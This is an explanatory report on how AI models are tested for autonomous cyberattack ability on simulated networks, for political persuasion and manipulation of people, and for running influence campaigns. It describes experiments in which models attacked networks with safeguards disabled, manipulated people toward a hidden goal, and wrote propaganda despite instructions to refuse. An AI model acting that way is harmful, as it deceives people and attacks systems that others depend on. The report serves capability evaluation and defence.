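In a cyber range, the agent has to plan all or much of an intrusion and recover when a step fails. AISI's *The Last Ones* simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The agent starts with access to the network. Human professionals need about 20 hours to complete the attack, according to Blockport. *Cooling Tower* simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery.

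In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Counting steps is useful because most runs end partway through, and a pass-or-fail score would treat a run that stopped at step 31 the same as one that stopped at step 2. But the average doesn't show whether the remaining steps are harder than the earlier ones.

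GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones later that month but not Cooling Tower, which no model had solved at that point, according to Digital Watch. By May, AISI had access to a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI points out that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of frontier capability. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may therefore publish a score that is too low.

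Neither range had active defenders, defensive software or any penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once someone had gained access to the network.

### Zero Energy

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy, the range that AISI reported on 1 December 2026, has no route to the objective deliberately built in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its purpose is to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves in a company network whose security design had been reviewed by specialists.

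Planting a route into the target system makes failure easier to interpret, because the evaluator knows that the task is possible. The evaluator can also measure partial progress by counting the steps the agent completes. But the agent only has to find a route that someone left for it. Without a planted route, the agent has to find a way in that the designers didn't intend, which is closer to what a real attacker does. However, a failure might only mean that no way in exists, and there is no fixed list of steps for measuring partial progress.

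AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design and found no complete route to the objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the network represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections included single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated security software on individual machines.

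The agent started on a machine with access to the network but had no login credentials. It had to gain administrative control of the research section by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI told the agent only its objective and gave it no internet access.

| Model | Runs that reached the objective | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
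| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short one further run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The Astra runs also make Sol's failures more informative, because they prove that the range was solvable. Every completed Astra run succeeded, so the success rate can't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still can. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of its predecessor's time and about 39% of the money. When models succeed on every run, an evaluator can still compare them by time and cost while building a harder range.

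AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the models "blew through" the defences the first time AISI tested them, according to News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI also observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

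### How the test conditions affected the result

Several conditions made Zero Energy easier than an attack on a well-run company. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. No security team watched the network, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a round-the-clock team time to notice and act. AISI also turned off some Windows protections that did not work well inside the simulation, including one that guards stored credentials. This could matter a good deal, since the objective was to recover a stored credential. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

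The most awkward flaw was a misconfigured router, which AISI's own review missed. It let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's admission that the models began from "a position of assumped compromise". The models still had no passwords, but the runs skipped the stage at which an outsider gets in, so they provide no evidence about that stage. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

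The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud identity provider, real users or old equipment. Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling a fully on-premises network unusual today. It is unclear whether these differences made the test easier or harder than attacking a large company, which has more machines to search and different defences to get past, but also has forgotten servers and employees who make mistakes. The objective was also narrow. The models had to recover one administrator's password hash, which is a long way towards stealing data or shutting a company down, but they didn't have to do either.

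The lack of internet access probably also held the models back. AISI says a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved the results, so it treats them as a minimum.

### What Zero Energy supports

The result is strong evidence that both Astra models can start inside a simulated network with serious but incomplete protections, without credentials, and take control of its most sensitive section with no human help. Luck can't explain 23 successes in 23 completed runs. The models also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which faced the same network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. The harder range makes that conclusion reasonable, though the misconfiguration means AISI can't say how much Zero Energy's actual difficulty differed from its intended difficulty.

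AISI's findings do not show that the models could break in from outside, work undetected, defeat cloud-based defences or succeed at another company. In all 23 runs the models attacked the same network, so the results are weak evidence of what share of real networks they could compromise. AISI considered the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the models' cyber capability.

The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, went beyond the test results, saying that the newest models could, "perhaps likely", compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he reasoned that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also said that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. A team that detects an attack still has to respond before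 it is over. Haigh's inference is plausible, but it depends on the NCSC's knowledge of how badly companies defend themselves, which AISI did not test.

### Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with three of its own test suites. The most realistic, FrontierCyber, gives the agent a security objective on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

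| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions, and the models' results did not match them closely. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels are therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to solving an Elite challenge. The overall increase is easier to trust because both models attempted the same challenges.

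Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether an agent can carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Astra's average success rate was 59%, against 27% for Sol, and it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. The two models were much closer on Irregular's set of small, well-defined tasks, because Sol had already scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Astra scored 100% on both. An evaluator who relied on those tasks would have seen only a small improvement, even though Astra's success rate on the long scenarios was about double Sol's.

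The exception was evasion, at which Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. This matters because Zero Energy's largest gap is its lack of defenders. If agents had improved at breaking in but not at avoiding detection, a watchful security team might still stop one that took over AISI's unmonitored network. But these tasks were short, so they can't show how Astra would behave during a 40-hour intrusion with someone responding to it.

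Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities it observed were not enough to attack fully hardened targets successfully. Irregular's tests differed from AISI's, which explains the apparent conflict with AISI's description of Zero Energy as a hardened network. AISI combined many components into a network and switched some protections off, whereas Irregular set objectives on individual products. Irregular also removed some protections. In one case, Astra broke into a browser's JavaScript engine while the sandbox, the browser's main barrier against such attacks, was disabled. Irregular notes that an attacker would ordinarily need a further flaw to get past the sandbox.

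OpenAI is less cautious on its launch page, where it reports that expert-led assessments found Astra could run code of its choice in hardened browsers by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning across these reports, so evaluators should list which protections were on and which were off, and readers should check for that list before comparing results.

### AgentCyberRange

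AISI's and Irregular's tests are private, so outsiders can't rerun them. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is an open alternative that includes the software needed to run it. One part has 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities, some of which the researchers planted. The other has 8 simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent starts from an entry point and has to extend its control.

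The researchers varied how much they told the agent. At a minimum, they gave it only the address of the web application or the network's entry point. At most, they also told it which pages were vulnerable and to what type of attack, or which known flaws the network contained. This design helps an evaluator tell whether an agent fails because it can't find a weakness or because it can't exploit one.

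GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's programming agent Codex, did best of the six systems tested. It solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. The hints doubled its success on web tasks, so much of the difficulty there lay in searching. But even with them it failed most tasks of both kinds, which suggests that search was not the only obstacle.

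Some of the networks contain security software or honeypots, which are decoy machines for catching intruders. The agents triggered honeypots, left warning signs, and performed inconsistently across repeated runs. Liu and colleagues concluded that existing systems were not yet reliable end-to-end attackers. That conclusion predates both Astra models and shouldn't be applied to them. The evidence about detection is still valuable because AISI's ranges provide so little of it. Rerunning the benchmark with Astra would be a good way to find out whether its stealth has improved too.

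Publishing a benchmark lets other researchers find its errors and gives smaller companies a test they could not build themselves, but the tasks and solutions can then enter the training data of later models. Evaluators can use an open range to check one another's methods and a private one for the score that informs a release decision.

### Kimi K3 and the lag behind closed models

The Astra results are for models that OpenAI runs on its own computers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model that people can run on their own computers, so testing it comes closer to measuring the capability an attacker would have.

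NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench and gives 95% confidence intervals. The two institutes, which assessed the model together, found that it trailed the leading American closed-weight models, whose developers keep the trained model to themselves. ExploitBench was still hard enough in July to help show this gap, but by September Astra had reached the maximum score.

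Models that trail the leading ones can still do harm, since the leaders were already completing simulated intrusions. How far behind they are matters more than whether they are behind. In a separate evaluation, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

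Haigh expects open models with cyber capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months behind closed models. Astra was released in September 2026, so that lag would put them between January and March. This estimate is extrapolated from earlier models, and the gap could widen again. But it gives evaluators of a closed model a practical reason to report capability separately from safeguards. The safeguards protect people only from that model, and defenders need to know what to prepare for when an open model catches up.

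### Trials with people

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Irregular's assessment and AgentCyberRange also cover agents working alone, so all three evaluations provide only indirect evidence about this uplift.

A direct trial would randomly assign people to attempt the same cyber range with the agent, with an older model, or with neither. Computer science students can stand in for novice criminals, but measuring how much the agent helps professionals requires recruiting professionals. Success could mean reaching the objective within a time limit, though counting completed steps would provide more information per participant.

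Such trials are expensive. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the agent and 40% with it. An evaluator would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person spent 20 hours on the task, roughly what professionals need for The Last Ones, the trial would take 3,200 hours of participants' time. Its results could also be out of date by the time it finished. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model solved Zero Energy in little more than a third of the time the older one took.

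A trial adds less when an agent succeeds alone almost every time. A novice who can set up the agent and get past its safeguards has most of what he needs, so the evaluator might do better to test whether novices can do both. Trials are most informative about agents that fail alone. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but a person with some experience might have recognised where it was stuck and redirected it. An evaluator who has seen only the unaided failures can't rule out that the model would considerably help such a person.

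## Testing whether personalised messages change minds

Whether a message persuades depends on who reads it, so evaluators have to test persuasion on people. The standard method is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which participants talk to the AI system. The groups should then be alike on average in every other way, so a later difference in their opinions is probably due to the AI.

### The steps of a persuasion trial

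Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three trials with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Their procedure is a good template:

1. Recruit participants. The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants passed a short writing test and read a consent form explaining that they might talk to an AI model.
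2. Measure their attitudes. Each participant received one political issue at random, rated three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing.
3. Assign them at random. Some talked to a model that argued for a set position, some read a fixed message, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.
4. Hold the conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they continued for seven, or about nine minutes.
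5. Measure again at once, on the same scale, and then debrief participants by explaining the study to them.
6. Measure again weeks later. One month after the first trial, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

The effect is the average final attitude in the AI group minus the average in the control group. Comparing only the AI group's attitudes before and after would be less reliable, since people may change their answers for other reasons, such as seeing the same question twice. Measuring initial attitudes is still useful because they explain much of the variation in final attitudes, which makes the estimate more precise.

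If people who dislike a pushy chatbot drop out before the final question, the chatbot will look more persuasive than it was. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants in the 2025 trials dropped out after assignment. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that these people hadn't changed their minds, and the main results held.

### Choosing the comparison

A trial can measure how persuasive an AI is by comparing people who talk to it with a control group that gets no persuasive message. The control group can still have a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had its control group chat with an AI model about a neutral topic, so both groups spent time with a chatbot but only one read an argument.

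Comparing an AI conversation with a fixed message from the same model shows how much the conversation adds to persuasion. In the 2025 trials, conversation made GPT-4o 41% more persuasive and GPT-4.5 52% more persuasive. Comparing AI with human persuaders shows what a campaign might gain by replacing its staff with AI.

To find out what personalisation adds, an evaluator has to compare an AI that has people's personal data with one that doesn't, keeping the model, style instructions and conversation length the same. Suppose a generic message moves people by 8 points and a personalised one by 8.4. A trial that compared only the personalised message with no message would measure an effect of 8.4 points, even though the personal data contributed just 0.4.

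A third group can receive messages tailored to someone else. If these messages work as well as the correctly tailored ones, the benefit came from something other than the match to the reader, such as a change in style when the model tailors its writing.

### How many participants a trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and δ is the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect. The 16 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7.

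Adjusting for people's first answers reduces the required sample by a factor of 1 − r², where r is the correlation between their first and final answers. The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 on a 100-point scale, and its last column assumes a correlation of 0.8.

| Effect sought | People per group, final answers only | People per group, adjusting for first answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | 144 |
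| 2 points | 2,500 | 900 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.43 points | about 54,000 | about 19,500 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants. This is a particular problem for tests of personalisation, because the extra effect of tailoring is likely to be much smaller than the effect of the message itself. A trial large enough to show that an AI is persuasive may be far too small to show whether personal data made it more persuasive.

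Follow-ups need more people for the same reason. If only 40% of a 5-point effect survives, the evaluator has to detect a 2-point effect, which takes 2,500 people per group instead of 400. If 70% of participants return for the follow-up, the trial has to begin with about 3,570 per group.

The 2026 trials paid participants about £12 an hour. At that rate, 15-minute sessions with two groups of 10,000 people would cost £60,000, before platform fees. An evaluator who can't afford this should at least publish the confidence interval, since a small trial may show "no significant difference" even when the advantage is large enough to be useful to a propagandist.

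### What personal data add

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an early test with all the relevant comparisons. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to their own demographic and political attributes, some read one tailored to incorrect attributes, and others a generic one.

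Averaged over the issues, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.226). Messages tailored to incorrect attributes moved opinion by 3.12 points, significantly less than the generic messages but not significantly less than the correctly tailored ones. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't clearly help either.

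The P value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points for the effect of tailoring. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it can't exclude a small one. Hackenburg and Margetts stressed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they had not concluded that personalisation doesn't work and expected other experiments to find advantages.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to have found one in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people in the United States debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

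Participants who debated the personalised GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than participants who debated a person without access to their data. Excluding ties, the personalised model was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812). Human opponents who had the same data were not measurably more persuasive than those who didn't.

But this comparison changes both the opponent and the personal data. Salvi and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by comparing personalised GPT-4 with ordinary GPT-4. In their 2025 article, they reported that the personalised version did significantly better (P = 0.04), but they withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, which changed the value to P = 0.07. They estimate that personalisation increases the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%,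 so the 2025 article can't be cited as proof that personalisation works.

The sample was too small to answer this question. Each of the two groups had 150 participants, and on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Participants also had to argue for a randomly assigned side, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 their views tended to shift towards that side. The outcome therefore combines the opponent's influence with the effect of arguing a case oneself.

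In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising messages, in trials large enough to detect a small difference. One put the participant's starting attitude and written explanation into the model's instructions. The other two used personal information, including age, gender, education and party affiliation, to train the model or to choose among its possible replies. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Together, the three methods added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), making conversations about 5% more effective, and none added more than 1 point.

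Other changes mattered more than personalisation. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Extra training for persuasion also brought a small open-weight model up to roughly the level of the older GPT-4o version. An evaluator who tests an open model only as released may therefore underestimate what a propagandist could do with it.

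### Why the findings on personalisation differ

The findings may barely differ, since the results from 2024, the corrected debate result and the large trials of 2025 are all compatible with a small benefit from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best argument for a policy may be the one that appeals to most people, which would leave little for tailoring to improve. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Small trials occasionally produce large estimates by chance, and those tend to attract attention.

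The other reading is that personalisation works but these trials used poor data or used it badly. It is hard to predict what would convince someone from their age and party. GPT-4's messages may also have put people off by relying on crude stereotypes of, say, older Democrats. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) matched messages to psychological profiles instead. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages had significantly more influence than non-personalised ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that pop-up warnings didn't remove the advantage of advertisements fitted to people's personalities.

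Even a model with no personal data adapts to the participant during a conversation, because it responds to what they write. Comparing "personalised" with "non-personalised" conversations therefore measures only the benefit of having personal data in advance. That benefit could be small if participants volunteer the useful information within a few messages.

The first reading is better supported when the personal data is limited to basic demographics and stated opinions, because the 2025 trials were much larger than the rest. They don't establish what richer data would add. The models in those trials received at most a short profile, an attitude score and a written explanation, whereas the Iranian operation that Anthropic described had thousands of archived messages to draw on. Personal data may also help a propagandist in ways these trials didn't test, such as choosing whom to contact.

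### Conversations about candidates

Policy opinions may be easier to change than a preference for a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether talking to an AI model changed people's candidate preferences in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do.

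The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump bot and Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris bot both moved towards the candidate they liked less.

These experiments measure a more politically realistic outcome than agreement with a policy statement. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. According to Nature Asia (2025), it is unclear whether the effects would recur in real political environments. Knowing the AI's aim could have made people more guarded, in which case a covert operation might be more persuasive. However, people who agree to such a conversation may be unusually willing to listen.

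### AI against skilled human persuaders

The 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues compared leading models with human persuaders, including the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. The best performers could win £1,000. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

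| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from the second trial alone, while the other leads come from a pooled analysis, so the coached row isn't strictly comparable with the rest. The coached debaters studied their earlier conversations, practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't improve their results significantly.

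The researchers then limited the AI's messages to the length of the debaters' and slowed its replies to match theirs. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Before the limits, it had written 294 words per message, almost instantly. The limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The number of claims was also closely correlated with persuasiveness across the groups of people and versions of AI. This is good evidence that much of the AI's advantage came from how much it could write. The trial can't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers restricted both together.

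The result means that the rules of the chat can determine who is more persuasive. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, but a real campaign would allow both. To estimate fairly what AI adds to a campaign, evaluators should let the staff use their usual tools.

The last trial measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p. The sums are small, but a donation of real money is harder to dismiss than a rating on a scale.

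### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

All these trials measure persuasion, which is not harmful in itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. A change in attitude can't show which of these took place.

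To study manipulation separately, researchers at Google DeepMind ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or health supplements. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and was instructed to use manipulative techniques. In another, it had the hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive or invent misinformation. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead. Comparing the conversations with the cards therefore measures what a conversation adds to slanted information, and would understate the model's total effect.

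The researchers measured how often participants changed their beliefs or took an action, such as agreeing to sign a petition or give up part of a bonus. In the public policy conversations only, they also measured how often the model used any of eight manipulative techniques, including false promises and appeals to guilt or fear. They used a language model to label the replies.

The model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. In the policy studies, however, participants in the two conditions changed their minds at about the same rate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging an opposing group was associated with more. Counting only manipulative phrases would therefore give an evaluator a poor estimate of how many people the model would influence, while measuring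 only opinion change would miss the manipulation.

The model had its largest effects on financial choices and its smallest on health choices, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US. A trial of British participants discussing tax policy is therefore weak evidence about propaganda aimed at Indian voters.

Testing for deception requires checking what the model wrote. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 factual claims. Its ratings on a sample closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to rely on information and 78% of the time under other instructions. But lying didn't seem to make the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false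 claims but was no more persuasive.

This is only partly reassuring, since participants in the 2026 trials were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied. Deception about identity needs a separate measure, because an agent that impersonates a friend deceives the reader even if everything else it says is true.

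### Consent, debriefing and the handling of data

Persuasion trials try to change people's political views, so evaluators need ethics approval and informed consent before they begin. On the consent form, evaluators can tell participants that they may talk to an AI, but withhold which group each person is in. After the final survey, Salvi and colleagues told participants whether their opponent had been a human or an AI.

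Some trials also require invented details. Akbulut and colleagues invented the charities, investment funds and supplements in their studies so that nobody could act on bad advice afterwards. They then corrected the record with a video, written text and a compulsory quiz. The quiz is a good precaution because people who want their payment may skip a page of text. The researchers measured small, low-stakes actions because they considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment.

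Ethical limits on an experiment can lower the persuasive effect it measures. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), the researchers told the model not to fabricate evidence or persuade by deception. A propagandist would not impose these restrictions. Evaluators should report them beside the result, as they would report which filters were on in a cyberattack test.

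The researchers in the 2025 trials debriefed participants before following up a month later, so the follow-up may understate how much persuasion lasts in people who aren't debriefed. Delaying the debrief until after the follow-up would give a more accurate measurement, but it would leave any false claims the model made uncorrected for that month, which the extra precision doesn't justify for most release decisions.

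The transcripts also need protection. AISI's policy prevented Hackenburg and colleagues from sharing most of theirs, because conversations often contain personal data and because transcripts labelled with how persuasive they were could help someone train a more persuasive model. They published 24 examples and the measurements needed to check their results.

### From a paid trial to a real audience

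People in these trials volunteered, received payment and paid attention. In the 2026 trials, the median persuasive conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. People who receive an unexpected political message can ignore it, and the trials did not measure how many would.

The effects also fade. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The charity trial had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

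By a rough calculation, if one in 50 people contacted completes a full conversation and the remaining effect is 1.9 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be about 0.04 points, far below the 12.9 points measured at the end of the chat. That shift could still be valuable in a close election, and a campaign might reach people more than once.

Changes in attitude may not lead to changes in behaviour either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on attitudes and on actions could be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to act politically. Lin and colleagues measured voting intentions, which are closer to the outcome that matters in an election, but people may not vote the way they say they will in a survey.

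All these figures measure the effect of one or a few conversations. Further conversations could sustain that effect or add to it, but researchers don't yet know whether they do. To find out, an evaluator could randomly assign some participants to a single conversation and others to one every month, then compare their attitudes after half a year.

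## Testing whether an agent can run an influence campaign

In a persuasion trial, researchers recruit the audience for the AI. A propagandist has to find an audience, set up accounts that people will believe and platforms won't remove, and keep them active long enough to gain a following. An agent that writes well may still be unable to keep twenty accounts running, so evaluators need to test these tasks too.

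### The tasks in a campaign

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides a campaign into ten phases. Operators study the population, design a narrative, set up accounts and publish their first material. They then relay it through other accounts, bring it into ordinary conversations and repeat it widely. After a quiet period in which the audience absorbs the material, they adjust the plan and assess the results.

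Several phases need the same skills, so an evaluator may find it easier to score the skills separately:

| Task | What an evaluator could measure | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Profile an audience | Traits inferred correctly from fictional records | Only within whole simulated campaigns |
| Plan and revise | Whether the campaign survives a changed objective | Only within whole simulated campaigns |
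| Obtain and keep accounts | Accounts still active at the end | Only within whole simulated campaigns |
| Write the messages | Style, techniques, accuracy | Many |
| Keep a persona consistent | Contradictions in views, style and life story | Views and style in single replies, but not life story over months |
| Answer replies | Quality of the response to an objection | Single replies, and conversations with human participants |
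| Coordinate accounts | Timing, division of roles, ease of detection | Only within whole simulated campaigns |

Writing has received the most attention, partly because software can score thousands of texts cheaply.

### Writing propaganda on request

*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) tested whether language models write propaganda when told to, and which rhetorical techniques they use. The researchers extracted the main claims of 1,000 news articles and had three models write propaganda-style articles based on such claims. Their classifier labelled as propaganda 99% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 99% of those by Mistral Small 3 and 77% of those by Meta's Llama 3.1. Three people also labelled 200 of Llama's articles, and the classifier agreed closely with each of them.

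Other classifiers counted the techniques. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as human propagandists did, and to national or group pride about three times as often. Llama 3.1 used name-calling about a third as often as the human propagandists. These counts measure style, which is a poor guide to influence. Akbulut and colleagues found that appeals to fear were associated with less persuasion, so GPT-4o's heavy use of fear might have made its articles less effective.

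Jose and colleagues also tried to stop the models from writing propaganda. Instructing GPT-4o in advance to stay factual and refuse such requests made no difference, and the classifier still labelled 99% of its articles as propaganda. They also trained Llama 3.1 to prefer neutral versions of the same articles, and the best of three training methods cut the share labelled as propaganda from 77% to 10%. Such training could help a company that controls its own product, but a propagandist could keep using the original open-weight Llama.

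For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the models alone rather than building agents that could plan a campaign and publish the articles. Their results therefore cover only the writing task.

### Keeping a persona consistent

*AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025), an earlier paper by the lead researcher on IO Factory, tested whether small models on ordinary hardware can keep up a political persona. Olejnik wrote eight personas, each with an ideology, a style, a tone and a stance, and gave them to four models, including one built into Google's Chrome browser. The models replied in character to 180 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They answered the original post in one condition and the comment that the poster had chosen as the best reply in the other.

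The four models wrote 11,520 replies and never refused. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well its style, tone and stance fitted the persona. Each model averaged between about 3.9 and 4.4, and scores varied more between personas than between models. A propagandist who loses access to one model could therefore probably switch to another without losing much consistency with the persona.

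The far-left and far-right personas became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument, which an evaluator would miss by testing only their replies to original posts. The judge classified 42% to 64% of their replies to original posts as extreme, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to counter-arguments.

No person checked the scores, and the judge was one of the four models under test. It gave its own replies the lowest persona scores, so favouritism isn't an obvious problem. But it may share the other models' stereotypes of how a far-right or sarcastic person writes, and real readers might not be convinced by replies that it scored highly.

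The test is also weak evidence about whether a model can keep a persona consistent over time. The models received the persona instructions again for each reply, so they never had to remember what their persona had written a month earlier or where it went to school. Olejnik lists memory as one of five components that an automated operation needs, but did not test it. An evaluator could test it by running one persona through several hundred exchanges and counting the contradictions.

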